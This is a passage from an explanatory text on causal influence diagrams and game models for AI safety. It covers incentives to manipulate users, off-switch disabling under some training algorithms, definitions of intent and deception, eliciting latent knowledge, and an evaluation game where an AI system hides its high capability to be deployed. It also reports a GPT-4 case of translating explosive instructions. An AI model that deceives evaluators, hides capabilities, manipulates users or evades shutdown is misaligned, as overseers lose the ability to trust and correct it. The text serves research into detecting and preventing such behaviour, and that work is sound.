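Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalize this fix in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm deliberately. Political opinions are an example, since few of us would want a company to rank them and reward its software for moving people toward the higher-ranked ones. The method leaves the environment unchanged and trains the agent only on the effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part.

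1. Choose a default action, such as showing balanced posts.
2. Work out what values the delicate variables would take under the default.
3. For each action the agent is considering, compute the utility it would get if the delicate variables kept those default values.
4. Train the agent to maximise this utility.

If balanced posts are the default, the calculation assumes that 10% of users are polarised whatever the system shows, so both kinds of post score 1.1. A cruder option is to hold the delicate variables at their starting values, which gives both kinds a score of 1 and is equivalent to the earlier fix. A designer can also supply a rule for how opinions would drift on their own. All three versions remove the incentive, as long as the assumed values don't depend on what the agent does.

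An agent trained this way still reacts to the delicate variables. Farquhar and colleagues describe a robot fetching an ice cream. The long way gives a reward of 1, because the ice cream melts. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the robot can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects 10. An agent trained on the path-specific objective, with the person's position held fixed, goes the long way. But if the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way. When a tenth of its actions are random, it sometimes pushes the person in by accident and then deliberately takes the short way, which raises its average reward to 1.43.

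Several earlier proposals are special cases of this method or close relatives of it. Many of them deal with reward tampering, where an agent interferes with its own reward. Everitt, Carey and colleagues observe in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* that a range of remedies work by removing a causal link, though their inventors did not start from causal graphs. One remedy is to judge future outcomes by the current reward function, so that the agent gains nothing by rewriting the function later, but the agent then has no incentive to learn a better one.

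The second step of the method is a counterfactual, and nobody can observe both what a user thinks after seeing polarising posts and what the same user would have thought after seeing balanced ones. Farquhar and colleagues concede that experiments can't identify these path-specific effects beyond a single time step. Researchers can compute the effects in a simulation, but in the real world they need further assumptions about how users' opinions change.

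### Influence without an incentive

The repaired recommender has no incentive to change users' opinions, but it can still polarise them as a side effect, just as Jones makes his garden path slippery when he waters his lawn for the sake of the grass. Suppose polarising posts are also more eye-catching, so that even a neutral user clicks on them 1.2 times rather than once. A system scored on users' original opinions then gets 1.2 for polarising posts and 1 for balanced ones. It therefore shows the polarising posts, and 60% of its users become polarised, as they did before the repair.

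Farquhar and colleagues accept this objection, a version of which they credit to Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman. If the posts that best suit a person's current views also radicalise, a system that is merely good at matching posts to people will radicalise them. Removing the incentive is enough only if the delicate part of the world is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. They compare something stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. One example can prove instability, but they know of no general way to prove stability.

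Farquhar and colleagues' own experiment shows both the benefit and the problem. They used an existing simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which small neural networks learn what to recommend. Users become more interested in whatever they see, and satisfied users come back more often. At intervals, the simulation replaces the worst networks with copies of the best. In their version, it picks the best by scoring the networks as if the recommendations had not changed users' preferences.

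Over 100 runs, the change reduced preference drift with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not eliminate it. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift, and an accurate one caused more because it kept showing people the same topics. An older remedy, which moves the networks to a different set of users at every step, slowed the drift at first, but the networks ended up more accurate and the final drift was larger.

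Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, introduces a separate concept for this, the *impact incentive*, which covers an agent's tendency to influence a variable either as a means to more utility or as a side effect. Carey and colleagues added the concept to their 2020 paper in a June 2025 revision. An impact incentive is much harder to rule out from a graph. If no directed path leads from the decision to a variable, the agent can't affect that variable. But if there is a path, as there is from posts to opinions, and the decision also matters to the agent's utility, then for some probabilities and utilities the best choice will have the side effect. The repair to the recommender removed the arrow from opinions to the score but left the one from posts to opinions, so it doesn't rule out this side effect.

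### What the graph doesn't settle

A positive result means only that the incentive exists for some choice of numbers. Suppose a polarised user yields 1.01 clicks instead of 2. Polarising posts then bring in 1.006 clicks per user and balanced ones 1.001, so the incentive to polarise users is tiny. If a polarised user yields 1 click, there is no incentive. If a polarised user yields half a click, balanced posts bring in 0.95 clicks per user and polarising ones 0.7, so the system has an incentive to keep people neutral. The graph is the same in all these cases. Negative results are stronger because they hold for any numbers, as long as the graph is right.

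Nor does an instrumental control incentive mean that the agent is aiming for the change it causes. Suppose we draw Jones's water bill as a separate variable between the sprinkler and his utility. On a dry day his utility is 6, and it would be 10 if the bill were what it would have been with the sprinkler off. By the definition, he therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the bill. But the incentive is to keep the bill down, and he raises it only as a side effect of watering the lawn, because wet grass is worth more to him than the extra money.

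All four definitions assume an optimal policy, so whether a system acts on an incentive depends on how capable it is. For example, a recommender that has never tried polarising posts has had no chance to learn that they increase its utility. The analysis also assumes a particular utility function, which a trained system may not have.

An agent's incentives also depend on its training algorithm. Everitt and colleagues analysed agents that a user can interrupt or overrule, and concluded that methods that search for the highest-scoring policy, such as evolutionary ones, favour agents that hide their policy and disable the off-switch. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, favours neither behaviour, because it calculates each update as if the agent will be free to take its best action at the next step. They drew a different CID for each type of algorithm, and experiments in small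 simulated worlds matched their predictions. So a CID of the environment alone may not be enough to predict what a learning system will do in it.

The test's results depend on which variables the modeller includes. Someone who draws an arrow straight from posts to clicks can still forecast 1.1 and 1.6 clicks correctly. But their diagram has no variable for opinions, so the test can't flag them, even though the system still polarises people. Farquhar and colleagues list this as one obstacle to using their method, since it is often unclear how to divide a real situation into variables.

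*A Causal Markov Condition for Value (2026)* automates a later step, placing the utility nodes. Its algorithm starts from a causal graph of variables that together determine value. It adds a utility node for each variable that contributes value of its own, with arrows into it from that variable and from the variable's direct effects. Variables that matter only through their effects get no utility node. This would make the second half of the directed path depend less on the modeller's judgment, but the modeller still has to choose the variables.

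### More than one decision

Most real systems make many decisions, and much less has been proved about that case. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, give the first complete graph test for value of information with several decisions. Complete means that whenever the test doesn't rule out value of information, some choice of probabilities and utilities for that graph makes the information valuable. Their result covers *soluble* diagrams, in which the agent can optimise its decisions one at a time in a suitable order. This excludes agents that forget things they need to know, like the player in the matching pennies example who couldn't remember his first move.

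There is still no complete test for diagrams that aren't soluble. Carey shows that value of information is possible in many graphs where the strongest existing test can't rule it out, and describes this as a step towards a complete test.

One way around the problem is to analyse one decision at a time and treat the agent's later behaviour as fixed. Farquhar and colleagues do this for path-specific objectives. *MONA* (2025) also analyses each action separately, for a training method meant to stop agents from using multi-step plans to cheat on their reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent chooses each action to maximise the total reward that follows. A MONA agent gets only the immediate reward for each step and an overseer's approval, which reflects how promising the step looks for the future.

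In the ordinary agent's diagram, directed paths run from each action through every later state to later rewards. In the MONA diagram, they run only through the state that the action directly produces, to the immediate reward and the approval. The theorem in *MONA* is that the ordinary agent has a control incentive on all later states and rewards, while the MONA agent has none beyond the current step. The claim about the ordinary agent is a little too strong, since the test shows only that it *can* have those incentives. The claim about the MONA agent holds for any parameters of the diagram, but it depends on the overseer giving approval before seeing the outcome. If the overseer waited, a directed path would run from the action through later states to the approval, and the incentive could return. Even if the overseer doesn't wait, the agent can still have an incentive to influence the approval,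 which depends on what the overseer believes.

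## How is one agent's manipulation of another represented?

In the recommender example, users' opinions followed a fixed probability table, but a real user who learns that a system profits from polarising people may discount what it shows. To represent that, we have to draw the user as a second agent, whose decision rule can change. How much the system can gain by influencing the user then depends on what the user expects the system to do.

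### Four reasons to care about a choice

In *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, Pfeffer and Gal (2007) asked what a MAID must contain for an agent to care which option it picks. They found four patterns of paths, all of which can occur in a job market.

- Direct effect. A directed path runs from the worker's decision to the worker's own utility without passing through anyone else's decision. University costs the worker 1 or 2 whatever the firm does.
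- Manipulation. The worker's decision affects the firm's utility by a path that avoids the firm's own decision, and the firm's decision affects the worker. In the variant where the firm values education for its own sake, workers study because a degree makes them worth hiring.
- Signalling. The worker knows something that matters to both sides, and the firm sees what the worker does. In the original game, temperament determines both what the firm gains by hiring and what a degree costs, so a degree can be a clue to temperament.
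- Revealing or denying information. The worker controls whether the firm finds something out. Suppose the firm sees a reference from a former employer only if the worker consents. What the firm sees is then a common effect of consent and temperament, and observing it opens a path from consent to the firm's utility. The worker need not know what the reference contains.

Manipulation is a neutral term here. It also covers ordinary incentives, such as an employer raising pay to get more effort.

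Pfeffer and Gal prove that if none of the patterns applies to an agent, all its options give it the same expected utility whatever it observes, so an analyst can replace its decision with a coin toss. They also prove a partial converse. If a pattern does apply, the agent's options differ in expected utility under some payoffs and probabilities, though perhaps not those in the game at hand.

*Identifying reasoning patterns in games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2012) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding these patterns. Antos and Pfeffer tried it on a game in which an employer hires the same worker twice without knowing whether the worker is good or bad. It found a pattern that is easy to miss: a very generous first offer makes both types work hard, so the employer learns little, while a moderate offer risks a poor first job but shows the employer whether to trust the worker with the second.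 The algorithm finds only the paths, so Antos and Pfeffer had to supply this explanation themselves. It also doesn't measure how much each pattern matters.

Such a list can also help identify suspects. *Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2011) describes an intelligence agency that may contain two traitors. Members whose decisions show manipulation, signalling or revealing-denying patterns have more opportunity for sabotage than other members, and the paths show which reports they might falsify. An investigator can work this out without knowing anyone's exact payoffs.

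### Following advice that contains no information

The theorem assumes that agents use *well-distinguishing* policies, meaning that no agent's choice depends on information that makes no difference to its own utility.

*Using Reasoning Patterns to Simplify Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2008) describes a card game that includes a third player, omitted here because they don't affect the argument. Player A sees a card that is high, medium or low with equal probability, and tells player B what it is, truthfully or not. B gets $30 for guessing the card correctly. A gets $10 if B guesses high, $5 if B guesses medium and $1 if B guesses low, whatever the card is.

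None of the four patterns applies to A. The message can affect A's payoff only through B's guess, it does nothing to B's payoff except through that guess, and the card itself doesn't matter to A. In one equilibrium, B ignores the message and guesses at random. A then averages 16/3 dollars and gains nothing by saying one thing rather than another. (Antos and Pfeffer print 17/3.)

In another equilibrium, A always says "high" and B always guesses whatever A says. B loses nothing, because the message contains no information and any guess is right a third of the time. A now gets $10 and would get $1 by saying "low". A therefore has an instrumental control incentive on B's guess in this equilibrium but not in the other. The graph is the same in both, with a directed path from the message through the guess to A's payoff.

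The theorem assumes that agents do not respond to irrelevant messages, so it does not cover the second equilibrium, in which B does. Antos and Pfeffer think this assumption is reasonable for software but doubt that it holds for people. This is a serious gap when auditing a chatbot, because a user who follows confident but empty advice behaves just like B.

Incentives in the hiring game also depend on the equilibrium. If everyone studies because the firm would reject a non-graduate, workers use the degree to influence the firm's decision. They can't do this in an equilibrium where nobody studies and the firm would hire a graduate no more readily than a non-graduate.

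### Information that hurts its holder

Learning more can make an agent worse off in a game, because other agents may react to the fact that it knows. This can't happen to an agent on its own, because it can always ignore what it has learned.

Suppose workers don't yet know their own temperament, and have to spend 3 on moving to the firm's town before it will consider them. A job is still worth 5, and the firm's payoffs are unchanged. If a worker stays away, the worker and the firm both get 0.

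- The firm has no way to test temperament. Half the workers are hard-working, so it hires everyone who comes. A worker expects 5 − 3 = 2 and makes the move. The firm averages 1/2.
- The firm has a perfect test, and workers know it. The firm now hires only the hard-working, so a worker expects 5/2 − 3 = −1/2 and stays away. The firm gets 0.
- The firm has the test, but workers don't know. They come, and the firm hires the hard-working half and rejects the rest. It averages 3/2.

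The test is worth 1 to the firm if it is secret and −1/2 if it is not. The firm might promise to ignore the results, but workers can foresee that once a lazy worker has arrived, the firm gains 2 by breaking its promise.

Both versions of the test add the same information link, from temperament to the job offer. They differ in whether workers can adapt to the link, which is the distinction between pre-policy and post-policy interventions. An analyst who treated the workers' behaviour as fixed and calculated the value of information for the firm alone would get 1, which is right only for the secret test.

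Agents can also gain by informing others. In an example from *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), a cautious player chooses between going left and right by comparing the worst outcome that could follow from each. Her opponent reveals something that rules out the worst outcome on the left. She switches from right to left, and the opponent's payoff rises from 2 to 3.

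### What does an agent intend?

An agent can have an instrumental control incentive on something that it changes only as a side effect, as in the example of Mr Jones's water bill. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines intention in a way that separates aims from side effects. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have been just as happy to take a different action, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

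Formally, an agent with policy π intends the outcome of a variable O if there is an alternative policy π̂ and a set of variables Y, including O, such that

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y held at the values it has under π]

and no smaller set would do. Ward and colleagues also let Y be held fixed only in some states of the background variables, so that an agent gets no credit for outcomes that would have come about by luck.

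On a dry day, Jones gets 6 by watering. If he left the sprinkler off but the grass were guaranteed to be wet, he would get 10, so he intends the wet grass. If instead only the high bill were guaranteed, he would get −4, so he doesn't intend the bill. If both were guaranteed, leaving the sprinkler off would give him 6, which satisfies the inequality, but the bill is superfluous because the grass alone is enough. Using a set matters when someone has several reasons for acting. A person may give to charity to help others, impress friends and save tax, when none of these alone would have persuaded them.

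Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graph test as an instrumental control incentive, which is whether a directed path runs from the decision through the outcome to a utility. Telling the grass from the bill therefore requires the numbers in the model as well as the graph. Hammond and colleagues show that causal games subsume the models behind earlier definitions of intent, incentives and reasoning patterns, so a modeller can work out all three from one diagram.

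The definition rightly refers to the agent's own model of the world. If a man on his way to murder his uncle runs over a pedestrian, not knowing that the pedestrian is his uncle, he didn't intend that death. But outsiders usually can't inspect an AI system's model of the world, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version, which tests whether the agent changes what it does when the outcome is guaranteed. The two versions agree if the agent adapts optimally to every change and keeps its original policy only when that policy is strictly better than the alternative.

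The behavioural version was tried on GPT-4, a 2023 language model, using a few hand-written prompts. When told to get the user to say "banana", GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit and stopped once the user had mentioned bananas. If the user mentioned apples instead, it kept hinting. These demonstrations are now of historical interest, but one exposed a problem unrelated to the model's age.

GPT-4 translated a French text for a user even though it contained instructions for making the explosive C-4. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Guaranteeing the outcome had changed GPT-4's behaviour, so by the definition it had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. It probably refused because the added sentence named the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions at first, or that the sentence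 might have changed how it weighed helpfulness against harmlessness. We can fix one variable in a diagram without intervening on the others, but the only way to tell a model in conversation that an outcome is guaranteed is to say so, and the model may react to the words.

### When does an agent deceive?

Ward and other colleagues had earlier used structural causal games to define deception. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition and test it on small games. A sender deceives a target about a proposition if

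1. the sender intentionally causes the target's decision,
2. the target believes the proposition, which is false, and
3. the sender does not believe it.

Belief is also defined by behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as it would have on seeing that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently on seeing that it was false.

In the first game, an army is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. The army knows its strength and either defends its position or retreats. An enemy sees the move but not the strength, then decides whether to attack. The enemy gets 1 for attacking a weak army or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The army gets 2 if the enemy doesn't attack. It also gets 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak, whether or not the enemy attacks.

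In equilibrium, the army always defends, and the enemy attacks only if the army retreats. When the army is weak, all three conditions hold. If the enemy were never going to attack, a weak army would get 3 by retreating and only 2 by defending, so it defends to prevent an attack. The enemy acts as if it had seen a strong army, and would have attacked if it had seen a weak one. The army also knows that it is weak.

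The definition is less convincing when the target understands the situation. In the hiring equilibrium where everyone studies, the firm would reject any non-graduate. A lazy graduate gets 3 but could have skipped university and got 5 if the job were guaranteed, so the graduate intends the offer. The firm treats the graduate as it would treat someone it knew to be hard-working, and would have rejected someone it knew to be lazy. By the definition, then, every lazy graduate deceives the firm. Yet the firm knows that half of its graduates are lazy and hires them because the odds are good enough. The enemy in the army game isn't mistaken either, since it knows that one defending army in ten is weak. The definition infers belief from a yes-or-no action, so it treats a reasonable gamble that goes wrong the same as a firmly held false belief.

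Whether lazy people deceive the firm also depends on the equilibrium. When nobody studies, the firm hires them on the same odds, but they don't deceive it. They would skip university even if the job were guaranteed, so they didn't skip it to get the job.

Sahbane and colleagues then compared two ways of training the sender, here the army, not to deceive. The first uses a path-specific objective, which trains the army as if its move had no effect on the enemy's. The army learned to defend when strong and retreat when weak. Against the same enemy, this honest policy gives the army an average payoff of 2.8, compared with 2.9 for always defending.

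In the second game, the sender sees a number and the target bets on what it is. The sender usually profits when the bet is right, but one time in ten it profits more from a particular wrong bet. The sender can earn something only by influencing the target, so the path-specific objective left it with nothing to learn. Honest reports and lies influence the target through the same arrow, so removing the arrow removes both. The other method, shielding, checks each new policy in every possible state and rejects it if it meets the definition of deception. With shielding, the sender learned to report the number truthfully. However, shielding needs a safe policy to start from, and checking every state is feasible only in tiny games.

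### What turns influence into manipulation?

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews how philosophers and computer scientists use the word "manipulation" and analyses it along four axes (incentive, intent, covertness and harm). It treats deception as a special case of manipulation, since one can manipulate people without giving them false beliefs. For example, someone might keep a friend from flying just by talking about real plane crashes.

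A causal graph is best at showing incentives, which appear as a directed path from the system through the person to the system's utility. But an AI system can manipulate people without this incentive. For example, a language model trained to continue internet text may copy the manipulative behaviour of the people who wrote it, and no path in a diagram of its reward would explain that.

Identifying intent requires numbers as well as a graph, as in the water bill example. Carroll and colleagues see problems with leaving intent out of a definition of manipulation. A system that tries random actions while learning may do something covert and harmful once, by accident, and most people would not call that manipulation. However, there is no agreed way to measure intent.

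Covertness is harder to represent in a diagram. Carroll and colleagues argue that someone who knows about an attempt to influence them is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. A missing information link can show that a person doesn't see what a system did, but often the person sees every message without knowing its purpose. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering people towards an objective hidden from them. An ordinary MAID can't represent a hidden objective, because all the agents know each other's utilities. Representing one requires a model in which agents can be mistaken about the game itself.

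Harm is counterfactual, so a structural causal game can compute it once somebody has chosen a baseline for comparison, but choosing one is difficult. If the baseline is the person's original state, a news service that keeps its readers informed counts as harming them. If the baseline is how the person would have changed without the system, somebody has to decide what "without the system" means for a social network, and whether the changes that would have happened anyway were good. Counting all deliberate influence as manipulation doesn't solve the problem either, because it would include a program that orders mathematics exercises so that pupils learn faster, since its purpose is to change what they believe.

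### One path, very different strengths

A directed path doesn't show how strong an influence is. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that conversations with models told to argue for a political side shifted people's answers, while conversations with models that only gave information had no detectable effect.

Diagrams of both kinds of conversation have the same arrow, from what the model writes to what the user thinks. How much a given text changes the user's opinion depends on the probability table for that opinion, which someone has to estimate from data.

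Persuasion also depends on the form of the message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with GPT-4o changed British participants' opinions 41% more than a static message did, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 changed them 52% more. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

### Can training make an AI system report what it knows?

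People could guard against deception by asking an AI system what it believes, if it answers honestly. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training a system to answer honestly, even about facts its trainers can't observe. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use causal influence diagrams to prove that a large class of training methods can't guarantee honest answers.

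The diagram has a variable Y that the question is about, some evidence, the system's answer D and an evaluator's verdict E. The system gets 1 if its answer matches the verdict and 0 otherwise. An answer is truthful if it is the actual value of Y, and honest if it is the most probable value under the system's own model. A system that instead gives whatever answer the evaluator would give is an evaluation simulator.

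In one of their examples, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and a system learns to predict the labels. If all the training labels are right, an honest system and an evaluation simulator give identical answers and get full marks. When both later see code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, the honest system reports the bug, but the simulator calls the code correct because the engineer would have.

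Friedl and colleagues prove three main results about this set-up:

- If the evidence is sufficient to determine Y and the system is capable enough, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. During training, rewarding true answers then rewards honesty.
- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can predict, every system that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator. An engineer who always overlooks the same kind of bug teaches the system to overlook it too. Random slips of attention need not have this effect, because the system can't foresee them.
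- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator.

The proof of the third result, the impossibility theorem, compares the goal of giving the right answer with the goal of matching the evaluator. The two goals favour the same policies in every training situation but different policies in some other situation, so training can leave a system that pursues the wrong goal unchanged.

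The theorem applies to training that is *indifferent*, meaning that it may produce any system whose behaviour is optimal in the training situations. The result follows largely from this assumption, because if nothing in the training favours honest systems over simulators, it may produce a simulator. The theorem gives no probability for that outcome. It does not rule out methods that use information about the system's internals, and Friedl and colleagues propose feedback based on interpretability tools.

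Other assumptions make the problem easier than it really is. The system and its trainers describe the world with the same variables, each question clearly refers to one of them, and the system is never wrong about what it observes. The evaluator reasons from a correct model of the world and makes mistakes only for lack of information. The first two results also require that the system's answer affects nothing except its own reward, so the answer cannot persuade the evaluator of anything. A system can therefore learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear even when it cannot change their minds.

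### A machine that has to learn what a person wants

Much of the conflict between an AI system and its users comes from giving the system a goal of its own, such as getting clicks. In an *assistance game*, which Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues introduced in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the system shares the person's goal. Only the person knows that goal, so the system has to infer it from what the person does.

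Modelling this as a causal game requires a chance variable for the person's aims and one decision each for the person and the machine. Information links run from the aims to the person's decision and from the person's decision to the machine's, but not from the aims to the machine's decision. The person and the machine have separate utility nodes with the same parents and the same formula.

Suppose Jones buys a robot mower. He is equally likely to want a lawn or a meadow, and the robot can either mow the garden or leave it. Jones and the robot each get a payoff of 10 if the garden turns out as Jones wants and 0 if it doesn't. Before the robot starts, Jones can mow a small strip by hand, which lowers each payoff by 1.

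If Jones mows a strip only when he wants a lawn, and the robot mows only when it sees a strip, they average (9 + 10)/2 = 9.5. In terms of the four patterns, Jones is signalling. The reverse convention, in which a strip means that he wants a meadow, is also an equilibrium and also averages 9.5. In a third equilibrium, the robot always mows, Jones never mows a strip, and they average 5. If Jones uses one convention and the robot uses the other, the garden is wrong every time and they average −1/2. Giving the robot the right goal has removed the conflict of interest but not the problem of several equilibria.

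No directed path leads from the robot's decision to Jones's aims, so the robot has no incentive to change them, but this is only because the diagram treats the aims as given. If the robot could alter Jones's tastes, and its utility depended on what he wanted afterwards, there would be a path from its decision through his tastes to its utility. It might then do best by mowing the garden and persuading him to want a lawn. The designer would have to choose between Jones's original and later aims, as with the recommender.

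The diagram assumes that the robot knows how Jones's behaviour depends on what he wants, and that Jones knows how the robot will interpret him. The robot couldn't learn from the strip without the first kind of knowledge, and Jones couldn't teach it without the second.

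## What if the agents hold different or mistaken beliefs?

Jones and his robot mower could coordinate only because each understood how the other would behave. An ordinary MAID assumes that every agent knows the whole diagram, including its probabilities and payoffs, knows that the others know it, and so on. Agents can still lack particular facts. The firm in the hiring game doesn't see a worker's temperament, but it knows that half of all workers are hard-working and how burdensome a degree is for each kind. It can't be wrong about these facts, or be unsure whether the workers know them too.

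### Turning doubt about the game into a chance move

In the late 1960s, the economist John Harsanyi showed how to treat uncertainty about the game as uncertainty about one move in a larger game. Suppose some firms find it expensive to dismiss people, so that a lazy employee costs them 5 instead of 2. These cautious firms hire only if the probability that the applicant is hard-working is above 5/9, while ordinary firms need only 1/3. Workers can't tell which kind of firm they are applying to.

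We add a chance node for the kind of firm. It has an information link to the job offer and an arrow to the firm's utility, but no arrow to the worker's decision. The result is an ordinary MAID, which we can solve as before. If one firm in five is cautious and nobody studies, the cautious firms reject everyone, so a worker's expected utility is 4 instead of 5.

The new node needs probabilities, and all the agents have to agree on them. This assumption is called a common prior. Every agent starts from the same probability distribution and updates it on what they have observed, so two agents can hold different beliefs only if they have observed different things. No agent can be certain of something false either, because updating on true observations never reduces the probability of the truth to zero. The model therefore can't represent a worker who is wrongly sure that all firms are cautious.

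### A separate game for each set of beliefs

Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, drop the common prior. Their incomplete-information MAID (II-MAID) consists of a set of agents, a set of *subjective MAIDs*, and one member of that set, S\*, which describes the true situation. Each subjective MAID S contains

- an ordinary MAID, and
- for each agent i, a probability distribution P_i^S over all the subjective MAIDs in the set.

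P_i^S(S′) is the probability that agent i gives to S′ when S is the true situation. Since S′ also contains everyone's beliefs, a set of only two subjective MAIDs can describe an infinite chain of beliefs about beliefs. The one restriction is that agents know their own beliefs, so P_i^S gives total probability 1 to the subjective MAIDs in which agent i's beliefs are P_i^S. An ordinary MAID is the special case in which every agent gives S\* probability 1.

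We could not describe the prisoner's dilemma where only Alice hears the new offer with a causal game, but her subjective MAID can specify whether she thinks Bob has heard it too. We can also describe a secret intervention as a change to the true game that leaves the agents' subjective games as they were.

### An AI system that misreads its test

The main example in Foxabbott and colleagues' work is an evaluation of an AI system, which has high capability with probability 0.1 and low capability otherwise. The system knows its capability and reports either "high" or "low". A human evaluator then decides whether to deploy it. The system gets a payoff of 1 if the evaluator deploys it and −1 if not.

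The evaluator is testing honesty, but the system thinks the test is about dangerous capabilities.

| | True game | Game the system believes in |
|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator sees | capability and report | report only |
| Evaluator gets 1 for deploying | an honest system | a low-capability system |
| Evaluator gets −5 for deploying | a dishonest system | a high-capability system |
| Evaluator gets 0 for | not deploying | not deploying |

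Two subjective MAIDs are enough to describe this case. In the true one, S^H, the evaluator is certain of S^H and the system is certain of S^A. In S^A, both are certain of S^A. The system therefore thinks everybody knows that the test is about capability, and the evaluator knows that the system thinks this.

If both knew the true game, the evaluator would deploy the system whenever its report was true, the system would tell the truth, and each would get 1. In the game the system believes it is playing, it does better by always reporting "low". The report then carries no information, but deploying is still worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 to the evaluator, so the system expects to get 1.

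When the agents play these two policies together, nine times out of ten the system has low capability, its report is true, and the evaluator deploys it. One time in ten the system has high capability and hides it from an evaluator who can see it. The evaluator then turns the system down, although an honest report would have succeeded. The system's average utility is 0.8 and the evaluator's is 0.9. These policies don't form a Nash equilibrium in either game.

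The mismatch could be much worse. Reporting doesn't itself reduce the system's payoff, so the system's game has another equilibrium in which the system always says "high" and the evaluator deploys it only if it says "high". A system that expected this equilibrium would make a false report nine times out of ten and get an average payoff of −0.8.

### Why no common prior gives these beliefs

If a common prior p existed, it would have to satisfy

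p(S′) = Σ_S P_i^S(S′) p(S)

for every agent i and every subjective MAID S′. In words, the probability of a situation equals the average probability the agent gives it. The system gives S^H probability 0 in both situations, so p(S^H) = 0. The prior would then rule out the true situation, and the evaluator could not have become certain of it by updating.

Foxabbott and colleagues conclude that the condition fails. The equation does have a solution, which puts all the probability on S^A, but that solution can't explain the evaluator's beliefs because no evidence can raise a probability from zero.

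The failure depends on the system being completely certain. Suppose it instead gives an honesty test a 1% chance, and the evaluator always knows which test it is. A common prior of 1% for the honesty test and 99% for the capability test now fits their beliefs, so we can again model the game with Harsanyi's hidden chance move. A high-capability system that expects the evaluator in the capability test to deploy it only after "low" still says "low", because that gives it an average payoff of 0.98, while honesty gives it −0.98. The predicted behaviour is the same as before, but the common prior adds the assumption that the evaluator also thought an honesty test very unlikely before choosing one, which is odd to assume about the person who designs the tests.

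Foxabbott and colleagues also cite a textbook result that consistent beliefs have measure zero among all possible beliefs, so beliefs picked at random would almost never fit a common prior. That shows how restrictive assuming a common prior is, but people don't pick their beliefs at random, and workers and firms that read the same labour statistics, for example, may come close to sharing a prior.

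### Equilibria in which almost anything goes

One can convert an II-MAID into equivalent game trees by turning each MAID in the set into a tree, using the method from the section on solving games, and carrying the agents' beliefs over to the trees. Foxabbott and colleagues prove that this preserves the agents' strategic options and their expected utilities, as each agent calculates them from its own beliefs. The equivalence holds only for the stage at which the agents already have their beliefs, because without a common prior there is no distribution from which nature could have drawn the situation.

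In a Nash equilibrium of an II-MAID, each agent's policy is optimal according to its own beliefs, given the other agents' policies. At least one equilibrium exists if the set of subjective MAIDs is finite, every variable has finitely many values, and the agents have perfect recall.

Foxabbott and colleagues think this is the wrong solution concept. A policy has to cover every situation that figures in anyone's beliefs, so the evaluator needs a plan for the capability test as well. But the evaluator is certain that no capability test is taking place, so its plan for the test doesn't affect its expected payoff. If the plan is to toss a coin, the system averages 0 whatever it reports, and always saying "low" is a best response. These policies therefore form an equilibrium, even though the system expects the evaluator to toss a coin when the system itself believes that deploying is worth 0.4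 and refusing is worth 0.

The example supports a stronger conclusion than the paper draws. If the coin makes the system indifferent, then always telling the truth and always lying are also best responses. Every possible reporting policy belongs to some Nash equilibrium, so the concept cannot be used to predict what the system will report.

A stricter concept, *Bayesian equilibrium*, requires a best response in every situation in the model, including those that exist only in an agent's beliefs. It would rule out the coin toss when the system always says "low". Foxabbott and colleagues prove that such equilibria exist for finite game trees with perfect recall, but they don't extend the result to II-MAIDs, because they regard Bayesian equilibrium as a concept for the stage before the agents have their beliefs. Bayesian equilibrium still wouldn't settle whether the system says "low" or "high".

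### Solving from the bottom of the hierarchy

Their alternative assumes that real agents don't reason about each other forever. In a subjective MAID of depth 0, all agents but one have fixed policies, so that one faces an ordinary decision problem. At depth 1, the other agents have beliefs about depth-0 MAIDs. At depth 2, they have beliefs about MAIDs of depth 1 or less, and so on.

To find the *recursive best response*, one solves the decision problems at the bottom, replaces the beliefs of the agents one level up with the policies found, and repeats until every agent in the true game has a policy. An agent that makes several decisions works out its last ones first. For the evaluation game, Foxabbott and colleagues use a hierarchy of depth 3:

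1. The system thinks that the evaluator expects truthful reports. An evaluator who expected this in a capability test would gain 1 by deploying after "low" and lose 5 by deploying after "high", and so would deploy only after "low".
2. The system expects that rule, so it always reports "low".
3. The real evaluator foresees this, sees the capability as well as the report, and deploys the system only when the report is true.

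Now each agent expects the others to act sensibly given their own beliefs. The method gives a single prediction because someone assumed, in the first step, what the evaluator expects at the bottom of the hierarchy. If the system thinks the evaluator expects random reports, it expects to be deployed whatever it reports, and the method no longer predicts any particular report. If the system thinks the evaluator expects every report to be false, it will always report "high".

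### An applicant who misjudges the firm

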